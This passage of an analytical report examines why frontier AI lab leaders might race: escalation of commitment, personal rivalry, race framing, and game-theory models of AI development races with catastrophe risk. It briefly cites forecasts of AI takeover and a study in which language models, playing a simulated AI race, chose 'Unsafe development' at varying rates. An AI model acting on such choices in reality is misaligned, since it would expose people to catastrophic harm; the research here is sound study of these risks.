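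The right stopping point also depends on who bears the harm. If each attempt exposes other people to $60 million of expected damage, its full cost is $160 million, and the company should stop after the first failure. A company that ignores this externality will make two more attempts even if its judgment is unbiased.

Keeping a project alive can also be worth the money even when finishing it looks like a bad bet. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of earning $300 million and an 80% chance of losing $100 million, an average loss of $20 million. If the company can pay $20 million to find out which it will be and finishes the product only in the good case, it gains $40 million on average. Elfenbein and colleagues designed their experiment partly because this option value is hard to measure in real firms, where a late exit may be either a bias or a sensible wait.

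Organisations may also persist because stopping has become expensive. The "Concorde fallacy" is named after the British and French governments' spending on a supersonic airliner. But according to an account quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, political and legal obligations kept both governments from pulling out, even though British officials privately considered the aircraft a commercial disaster. Anthropic's $417 billion in future leases could have a similar effect. The company owes the money for any leases it can't cancel whether or not it trains another model, so slowing down would save less than it would at a company without such contracts.

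### What helps people stop

One remedy is to set limits in advance, such as a budget, a date or a test result at which the project ends. In one allocation experiment, people escalated when the bad news was ambiguous but not when it was clear, and they escalated less when they had a goal or standard to compare the results with. Elfenbein and colleagues recommend automatic decision rules for the same purpose but did not test them.

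Another remedy is to give the next decision to someone new. Staw's task in effect compares people who made the first choice with successors. In the newer American data, successors facing bad results gave the failing division $1.4 million less, out of $20 million, than people who had made the first choice, a modest improvement. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. They found no support for another common prescription, lowering the risk of failure. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) revisited Staw's experiment to test whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and got mixed results.

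A company can also leave the founder in charge but have someone else judge the evidence. The exit experiment suggests this might work. Its advisors saw the same results as the entrepreneurs but had no stake in the company, and they were nearly right about when to close it. A safety team inside a lab is less independent than those advisors, because its members may own shares and their careers may depend on the person whose plan they are judging. Outside evaluators are closer to the advisors' position if the lab pays them the same whatever they find.

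Imposing such remedies can also provoke resistance. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from standing by bad loans. The effort partly backfired as officers found ways round it, but the bank still seems to have benefited overall. Past mistakes may matter too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one. A founder who remembers stopping too early may therefore need different safeguards from one who remembers stopping too late.

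### Bad news at a growing company

When Anthropic's revenue rises 45% in a quarter, a leader who invests more is responding to good news. A frontier lab with growing revenue is not a failing project in the classic sense, so the theory applies only if the leader has made some other bet that can fail while the business does well.

The heads of these labs have made at least one such bet, which is that they can make their models safe as fast as they make them capable. Bad news for that bet would include a model that does worse than expected on a safety test, a safeguard that is late, serious harm after a release, and the discovery that a method of monitoring models has stopped working. Some leaders have also bet that a careful lab at the frontier will make its rivals more careful, so evidence that rivals are cutting their testing would be bad news for that bet.

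Bad news about safety is usually ambiguous. A worrying test result may mean that the model is dangerous or that the test was badly designed, whereas revenue figures are clear and arrive every quarter. A leader who wants to believe the plan is working can easily find evidence for it.

If escalation shapes these decisions, leaders will rewrite limits they set in advance, mostly to loosen them, and will do so shortly before those limits would delay a model. Companies also have honest reasons to revise their frontier safety frameworks, but a company that is simply learning should tighten some limits and loosen others, at various times.

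Escalation also predicts that the people who made the original bet will be more likely than later staff or outsiders with no stake to explain away a warning by blaming the test, calling the incident a special case or saying that the next version fixes the problem. The Utah founders who received reminders of their forecasting errors seem to have found excuses in much the same way. If later staff and outsiders read the evidence as the founders do, a founder's attachment to the plan is probably not what keeps the lab going.

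## The case that rivalry makes leaders take more risk

Rivalry is competition with a particular opponent whose history with the decision maker raises the personal stakes, so losing to them hurts more than losing the same amount to a stranger. It differs from overrating one's chances or sticking with a failing plan, which founders can do without thinking about anyone else.

### What makes a competitor a rival

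*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) compares rivalry to friendship. Both are relationships that develop over time and exist in the mind of the person who feels them, so one company head can see another as a rival without being seen as one in return. Ordinary competitors, by contrast, are interchangeable. A firm that cares only about its market share should react the same way to losing a million customers, whoever takes them.

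Earlier research traces rivalry to similarity, repeated competition and close results. People tend to compare themselves with similar opponents, and opponents who meet repeatedly come to measure themselves against each other. After a close result, people keep thinking about how the contest could have gone the other way. Among American university basketball teams, for example, rivalry was stronger between universities that resembled each other, had played each other more often and whose games had been decided by narrower margins.

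The heads of frontier labs fit this description well. They run similar companies that release competing models several times a year and often trade the lead. Some of them worked together before they competed.

### Rivals and rule-breaking

In 1993 British Airways executives admitted in a libel case that they had run a campaign against Virgin Atlantic, which included stealing confidential data and telling Virgin's customers that their flights were cancelled. Kilduff and colleagues use this as an example of what rivalry can lead to. But Virgin was also taking British Airways' customers, so money alone might explain the campaign. In their four studies, Kilduff and colleagues try to separate the effect of rivalry from that of money.

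One study, by Kilduff and colleagues, covers 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league between 2002 and 2009 and treats teams from the same city as rivals. Referees showed an average of 6.0 yellow cards when rivals met and 4.3 in other matches, and the difference remained after adjustments for league position, recent form, attendance and how strict the referee usually was. Red cards were also more common, at 0.50 a match against 0.33. However, a referee who expects trouble between local rivals may show cards more readily.

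The experiments don't have this problem. In one, 65 students at Ohio State University believed they were advising a student at another university who had to choose between two options. The first option paid the adviser 80 cents and the student 40 cents, and the second paid the reverse. Only the adviser knew which was which. Half of the advisers lied when they thought the student attended the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, but only 12% lied when they thought the student attended Berkeley or Virginia. Dislike of the other university did not explain the gap.

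The other two experiments asked people to imagine selling used equipment to the owner of a competing car dealership. They had one other offer, of $25,000, and wrote an opening message to the buyer. In the first, 56% of sellers misled the buyer about their other offer when the instructions described the buyer as an evenly matched competitor of 20 years, compared with 33% when the buyer was a newcomer. In the last experiment, 243 people instead imagined negotiating with someone they knew. Among those who thought of a rival, 47% misled the buyer, compared with 25% for some other competitor and 19% for an acquaintance.

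The difference between the last two percentages could easily be chance, so competition without rivalry had little clear effect on deception. It did make people somewhat more willing to consider other dubious tactics. Sellers invented a specific false price about as often whoever they faced, but when facing a rival, far more of them misled the buyer by hinting at a "very good" offer or at several interested buyers. If lab heads behave similarly, rivalry would probably lead them to describe their safety work in flattering terms more than to invent test results.

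People who thought of a rival said that more of their self-worth depended on the outcome. They also cared more about their status relative to the other person, and more about winning than about how they won.

### Rivals and risk

These results do not show that rivalry makes people take risks, because lying when nobody can find out involves no risk. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied risks that break no rules, starting with 2,048 professional American football games played between 2002 and 2010.

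After a touchdown in American football, a team can kick for one extra point, which works 98.6% of the time, or try a harder play for two points, which works 45.7% of the time. The kick is worth 0.99 points on average and the harder play 0.91, so a coach who picks the harder play is mostly choosing more risk. Coaches chose the harder play after 6.7% of touchdowns against historic rivals and 4.9% against other teams, after adjustments for the score, the time left and the strength of the teams.

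To and colleagues found a smaller difference on fourth down, a team's last attempt to advance far enough to keep the ball. Kicking is the cautious choice. Trying to advance is riskier because a failed attempt gives the opponent a better position. Coaches took the risk 13.0% of the time against rivals and 12.1% against others. Their attempts were no more likely to succeed against rivals, so they don't seem to have been spotting better opportunities. Neither difference is statistically significant without adjusting for how much risk each team usually takes and for differences between seasons.

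A laboratory contest produced a larger effect. To and colleagues recruited University of Arizona students who felt strongly about their university and its rival, Arizona State. Each student played a card game against an opponent who secretly worked for the researchers and wore either an Arizona State hat or one from the University of Colorado, which Arizona fans hardly regard as a rival. In each round, students turned over as many of 32 cards as they liked. Thirty cards were worth 10 points each, but either of the other two wiped out all the points from that round. In four of the five rounds, the researchers placed the bad cards late in the sequence to see how far students would go.

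In those four rounds, the 137 students in the final analysis turned over an average of 20.2 cards against a rival and 17.3 against a non-rival. A calculation from the stated rules puts the best average score at about 47 points a round, achieved by stopping after 10 or 11 cards. Always stopping after 17 cards gives an average of 36 points, and always stopping after 20 gives 27. The student with the higher total also won $1, which could justify some extra risk, but the prize was the same against both opponents.

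Students' heart rates rose by about eight beats a minute against a rival and three against a non-rival. Students whose heart rates rose more tended to turn over more cards, as did those who focused more on possible gains.

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, had already used this kind of excitement, which they attributed partly to rivalry and time pressure, to explain why people overbid at auctions. As Kilduff and colleagues note, bidders are more likely to exceed their own limits when they face a few competitors than when they face many. If people simply bid more when there was more competition, the opposite would happen, but the finding makes sense if bidders can pick out a few opponents and come to see them as rivals. Frontier AI companies also face only a few serious competitors.

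Prices at real auctions are harder to interpret. At one live charity auction of 65 decorated cow sculptures, the average price was $32,300, nearly eight times the auctioneers' estimate. Auction fever may have raised the bids, but bidders may also have wanted to give to charity. Researchers still dispute whether auction fever exists.

### Calling it a race

Race framing means describing a situation as a contest to be first. It could make people less cooperative even if they have no history with their opponents.

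The best-known evidence that a description can do this comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students and Israeli pilots played it over several rounds. Some heard that it was called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game, but the payoffs were identical. According to Mitchell Hamline law school's guide to a classroom version, the *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), players of the Wall Street Game were far less likely to cooperate, and most of them ended up with fewer points.

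The game's name affected players' choices much more than people had expected when they tried to predict those choices, while players' reputations did not predict who cooperated. These results are a problem for any explanation of AI companies' decisions that rests on their founders' personalities. A leader with a reputation for caution may hurry like everyone else once people in the industry call their situation a race.

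The name may work by changing what players expect of each other. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may want to cooperate but expect betrayal, and so decide to betray first. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the rhetoric of an AI race could similarly undermine cooperation on responsible development. A lab head who believes that all the other labs are racing will see a proposal to slow down together as naive at best.

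### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite that argument as one reason for testing how people behave in such a race. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each player represented a company competing for "technological supremacy".

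In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

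Unsafe development also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 units and the Unsafe player 2.4.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% chance of a setback. Players who tied for first place faced this risk too, but losers did not, and a setback never harmed the other player.

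| Average earnings in units if neither player ever changes strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe against Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe, and neither would gain by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. But a player whose opponent always chooses Unsafe earns more by doing the same, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

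Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choices in a set of gambles before the race did not predict how they played. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

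They then explored the data for other patterns. Such results need more caution, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The strongest pattern was that people responded to each other. An opponent's Unsafe move multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 64% of the time.

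Even this estimate depends on the method. Some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout the race, so one player's last move will predict the other's next move even if neither is reacting. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for these differences, and in it the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

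The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left out players' first-round choices, the p-value rose to 0.113. The estimated reduction applies only when both players have just played Safe. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do it again. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate partly because Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many people who liked playing Unsafe from the start.

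A player may respond to an opponent's Unsafe move with another simply to earn more, without feeling any rivalry. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, if the opponent plays Unsafe just once, a player who always chooses Safe finishes half a step behind and earns 8.6 units. A player who responds with one Unsafe move ties and earns a total of 60 units, with a 10% chance of losing them all, for an average of 54.

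The players were also strangers, with no history before the race began. Everyone read the same instructions about a technological race, so the experiment can't show whether calling it something else would have made people more careful.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play against each other under the same rules. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

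People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted most of the races into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while nearly all the races played by the two Claude models fit just two of the patterns. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's choices.

Instructing models to play with the most daring personality instead of the most cautious also raised their Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to their play. Some models may not follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated players like these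 are a poor substitute for people in studies of how founders compete.

### Would company heads react in the same way?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online participants who stood to gain a few dollars, so it is hard to know how they would behave with more at stake. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied a television game show whose contestants played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for more than $20,000 on average. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often for sums that most people would consider large but looked tiny beside the other amounts on the show. Company heads may likewise treat a $20 million delay as trivial or disastrous depending on what they compare it with.

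The football coaches are the closest match to company heads, since they are experienced professionals with a lot to lose. Rivalry still seemed to affect them, but it changed the likelihood of either decision by less than two percentage points. They also had to decide within seconds, in front of a crowd, while the head of an AI lab usually has days or weeks to set a launch date and can ask for advice. To and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rivalry may matter less when people decide in advance, because they are calmer.

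Rivalry might make leaders more cautious. Staw and two colleagues proposed in 1981 that people under threat fall back on familiar, conservative strategies. To and colleagues found that rivalry increased risk-taking on average, and people who imagined negotiating with a rival did not report feeling more threatened. But rivalry had no detectable effect on the fourth-down decisions of teams at least 14 points ahead, possibly because they had a lead to protect. Decisions after touchdowns did not follow this pattern, so the fourth-down result is only a tentative reason to expect more restraint from a lab that is well ahead.

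Companies that meet in many markets sometimes avoid attacking each other in any of them. Kilduff and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation in the other markets, not to a weaker sense of rivalry, so two company heads could detest each other and still avoid a price war. AI labs also meet in many markets, and some depend on each other, as when Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. But fear of retaliation restrains price cuts better than it restrains cuts to safety testing. Competitors notice a price cut at once and know it is aimed at their customers, but they may never learn that a lab tested a model for one week instead of three.

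### What rivalry predicts about safety decisions

If competitors' moves affect safety decisions, we would expect labs to shorten tests, loosen restrictions or move launches forward more often just after a competitor releases or announces a model than at quieter times. Labs may also do this more often when they are behind, although the evidence for that is weaker. Neither pattern would show that rivalry was the cause, because a level-headed manager protecting the company's revenue might do the same.

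The two explanations lead to different predictions when a leader faces two equally dangerous competitors but has a personal history with only one. Suppose both release models of the same quality at the same price, and each takes 5% of the lab's customers. A leader who responds only to the market should cut testing equally in both cases, while one driven by rivalry should cut more to catch the personal rival, and may hurry even when that rival's product threatens little revenue. A successor with no such history should react less strongly to the same competitor.

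In real cases, personal rivalry is seldom this easy to separate from business competition, because the similarity that makes two company heads rivals also makes their companies compete for the same customers. The most informative cases are those where a leader's personal rival runs a minor competitor, or where someone the leader hardly knows runs the most threatening one.

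## The case that racing is a rational response to the market

Market pressure might lead a company to cut a safety test short even if it were run by a hired manager who had no personal rivalries, had no pride invested in the current plan and judged every probability correctly. If customers and investors go to whoever releases first, a manager who waits will lose them, and the board may then appoint someone who won't wait. On this view, any competent person in the same position would do the same, so a founder's overconfidence, stubbornness or rivalries don't help explain the decision.

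### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each is equally likely to win and expects 50. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but its speed creates a 5% chance of a disaster in which both labs lose everything. The fast lab then expects 0.95 × 80, or 76, and the careful one expects 0.95 × 20, or 19. If both are fast, they are again equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster rises to 10%, so each expects 45.

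A lab gets a higher payoff by moving fast, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab is careful, moving fast yields 76 instead of 50, and if the other lab is fast, it yields 45 instead of 19. So both labs move fast and get 45 each, although each would have gotten 50 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even when neither lab is biased.

Now suppose that a lone fast lab wins only 55% of the time and that each fast lab adds a 10% chance of disaster. If the other lab is careful, going fast brings 49.5 and staying careful brings 50. If the other lab is fast, going fast brings 40 and staying careful brings 40.5. Staying careful is now slightly better in both cases.

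| What the first lab expects | A lone fast lab wins 80%; each fast lab adds 5% danger | A lone fast lab wins 55%; each fast lab adds 10% danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labs careful | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first lab fast | 76 | 49.5 |
| Only the other lab fast | 19 | 40.5 |
| Both labs fast | 45 | 40 |

Neither change would have been enough alone. A lone fast lab expects 52.25 if only its chance of winning falls, and 72 if only the danger rises. In general, if *w* is a lone fast lab's chance of winning, going fast is the better choice as long as each fast lab adds less danger than 1 − 0.5/*w*. The limit is 9% when *w* is 55%, 17% when it is 60%, and 37.5% when it is 80%. So if speed improves the odds of winning enough, a level-headed manager will accept dangers that would appal an outsider.

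In the example, a lab that hurries also imposes losses on others. With the original numbers, when one lab hurries, the prize's combined expected value to the two labs falls from 100 to 95. The fast lab bears four points of that loss and the careful lab bears one, which is the hazard externality between them. People outside the industry may bear far more. If a disaster would cause them a loss of 2,000, each fast lab imposes an expected loss of 100 on them, as much as the whole prize, and neither lab has a commercial reason to take that loss into account.

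### How many competitors, and how hostile

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model of such a race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also feel some "enmity" towards each other. At an enmity of 0, they don't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a competitor's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

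If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and have an 80% chance. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, they choose 1 and the risk falls to zero.

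In the model, information about capability raises the risk of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When two teams each know their own capability but not the other's, the chance of disaster is 67% with full enmity and 56% with half. This gives some reason to worry when labs learn exactly where they stand, although secrecy can also make agreements between them harder.

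The players in this model are perfectly rational, but they factor enmity into their decisions. This enmity closely resembles what psychologists call rivalry, so the model explains how rational people act on their hostility but not where it comes from.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects racing to leave it worse off overall.

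Dziuda explained why in an interview with her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. A lab head who warns of catastrophe while building the technology is therefore not necessarily confused or insincere. In the model, such a leader also has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to cut safety.

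Adding competitors can make a race less dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology, and the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Anyone stricter than that player gives up a competitive advantage without making the world safer, so all the players end up with the same restrictions, however differently they weigh winning against disaster. Adding a third or fourth player makes it less likely that a small relaxation will decide the winner. If players fear catastrophe more than they value winning, a contest between two is the most reckless.

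Polborn also finds that only the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose the restrictions can become. If one of five founders cares far more than the others about winning, the other four may match that founder's restrictions, even if they are level-headed. An observer who compared the five labs would find the same loose restrictions at each and might conclude that personality made no difference, even though one founder's personality had set the standard for all five.

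### Who bears the danger

A lab that speeds up reduces its competitors' chances of winning and also exposes them to danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each effect contributes to a race. The model covers a future period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Slowing down lowers the danger because safety research continues in the meantime and makes the more powerful models that come later safer.

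| Three labs in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, arriving early half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, arriving early twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Competing, but with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Following a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

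The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them as illustrations, not estimates. The common rule is the one that would maximise the labs' joint profit. A rule that also accounted for harm to everyone else could be stricter.

Gan compares how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept the month if it cuts the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by 0.25 points, which is just enough to compensate them for receiving their profits later. Racing labs require 8.3 points. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, because a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes and each lab counts only its own. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 points.

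The externality magnifies the effect of the contest, so it matters more than these figures suggest. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan removes the externality first. The two figures fall to 69% and 20% when racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. One lab acting alone can achieve only part of what a rule could. If it slowed to the common pace, its competitors would still spend 35% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

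Gan's calibration can't show that labs race because of the prize. Gan assumed that putting half their computing power into capability was the labs' best choice, then worked out how much arriving early must matter for that to be true. If labs hurried because their founders overrated the prize, this method would still lead us to attribute their hurry to the prize itself.

Even in this model, a short delay makes little difference. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched competitors wins 55% of the time instead of a third, but one that arrives a month early wins only 35% of the time. By Gan's formula, a month's delay reduces a racing lab's expected value by about 2.75%, so a week's delay reduces it by about 0.6%. A week of extra safety testing would make up for the delay if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 91%. The market may therefore explain why labs race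 for years, but not why a lab would skip a particular week of tests. The delays would add up, though, if every test delayed the research behind the next model.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest claim for the market explanation. If a catastrophe would strike the loser of a race as surely as the winner, a player faces that catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. The harm then cancels out of the decision, so making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and predicts that they would not stop even if smaller disasters happened along the way.

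That result depends on the assumptions that the opponent will deploy anyway, that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. In the example of two labs, one lab's care does reduce the danger, because it keeps the total at 5% instead of 10%. Tan also finds that the suicide region closes if firms are liable for enough of the damage or if the winner must share enough of the prize. Lab leaders could agree among themselves to share the prize, so they need not treat the payoffs as fixed.

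### When self-interested firms hold back

Rational firms don't always race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what that knowledge covers. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits.

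When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that neither firm would want to change on its own. When the risk is high, racing cannot be an equilibrium, but pacing can, where the leading firm stops at some point and waits for safety knowledge or its competitor to catch up. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

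Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety makes them grow by 5%. Two evenly matched firms then do better by pacing together if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, though the risk may have to be higher to deter either firm from pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

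A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. Each side chooses whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause, and the danger depends only on whether the winner's system is safe. If the other side pauses, pausing is better than building once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

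In this game, each side would still build if it expected the other to, because a second builder adds no danger. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but will settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. Neither side wants to break an agreement the other keeps, so the difficulty is knowing whether the other side is keeping it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can cause firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are alike. But a firm may also delay to learn for free from its competitors' experiments. A manager who cared only about profit might therefore let another lab release a risky kind of product first.

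### The beliefs that go into the calculation

These models show how rational players act on their estimates of the prize and the danger, but not whether those estimates are right. Overconfidence and race framing affect the estimates.

Suppose a lone fast lab would win 60% of the time, but its leader has heard so much talk of a race that he or she believes the figure is about 80%. With accurate beliefs, the leader should be careful if hurrying adds more than a 17% chance of disaster, but the inflated figure raises that threshold to 37.5%. A leader can also reach the wrong answer by underestimating the danger, for instance by overrating the lab's safeguards. In either case, the leader would be responding rationally to a partly mistaken picture of the market.

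If a fast lab really does win 80% of the time and adds only a 5% danger, even a leader with perfect judgement will race, and correcting anyone's biases will change nothing. Psychology affects the decision only when the true figures are close enough that a misjudgement could change which choice looks better. Overconfidence can also reduce the temptation to hurry. A founder who believed a careful pace would win 77% of the time would see no point in hurrying, which offers only a 76% chance of success once the added danger is counted.

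Estimates of the danger are especially prone to wishful thinking because nobody can measure it directly. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would stop the work if the chance of the explosion destroying the earth was above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

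Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and the 75% for a race at full speed. These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but the range is wide enough that people can choose one to justify their decision. If racing at full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, Gan's model could not explain labs spending half their computing power on capability, no matter how decisive it was to arrive early.

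According to the LessWrong post, Musk and Amodei have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so they can't be ignoring the danger altogether. If they think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer a pause that everyone keeps. But continuing to build would still make sense for them if they expect others to build, and race framing strengthens that expectation.

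Competition punishes some mistaken beliefs, as a defender of the market explanation could point out. A company that overestimates demand, for example, soon has unsold stock. But competition favors labs that underestimate the risk of a rare disaster, because the disaster almost never happens and in the meantime they grow faster than labs that judged the risk correctly.

*Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and a co-author, 2025) argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and overestimate its private benefits. There is no record of AI catastrophes yet against which to check the claim about risks, but many companies have raced to be first in other markets, and their results are evidence about the benefits.

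### How often pioneers keep their lead

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, tracing each category's history through publications from the time. Earlier research had found that the first company in a market usually kept a large share of it, around 30% on average. That research relied on surveys of surviving companies, and a successful survivor may describe itself as the pioneer when the real one has gone out of business.

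They found that 47% of pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and they led only 11% of the categories. Companies that took the lead during a market's early growth did much better. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers.

These results count against the belief that whoever is first wins, but they don't show that delay is harmless. Most of the categories were consumer goods, few of which had network effects as strong as those of a messaging service. Companies that entered 13 years late may have succeeded because they had more money or a better product, and might have done even better if they had entered sooner. A lab's decision about whether to test for another month also differs from a company's decision about whether to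 enter a market years after someone else.

The study does undermine the inference that because a market will have a leader, the leader will be whoever arrives first. A market can concentrate heavily around a company that arrived late. In the example of two labs, the prize would still be worth 100, but the fast lab's chance of winning it would be much closer to 55% than to 80%.

### The cost of growing too fast

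Speed can also fail commercially, even without a safety failure. In *Getting Big Too Fast* (2007), John Sterman, Rebecca Henderson and two colleagues simulated two firms selling a new product whose costs fall as a firm gains experience. A firm that expands quickly and cuts prices can therefore gain a self-reinforcing advantage, which is the usual argument for growing as fast as possible.

But the simulated firms needed time to add capacity and couldn't forecast demand perfectly. When the market changed slowly, they could correct their mistakes, and aggressive growth worked about as well as standard theory predicts. When demand rose quickly and then levelled off, the aggressive firm was left with capacity it couldn't use, and the cost of that excess outweighed the advantage of being bigger. The strategy therefore did worst in fast-moving markets, where it probably seems most urgent.

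In frontier AI, too, demand changes fast and companies must order capacity years ahead. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company expected to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $81 billion, extrapolated from recent sales.

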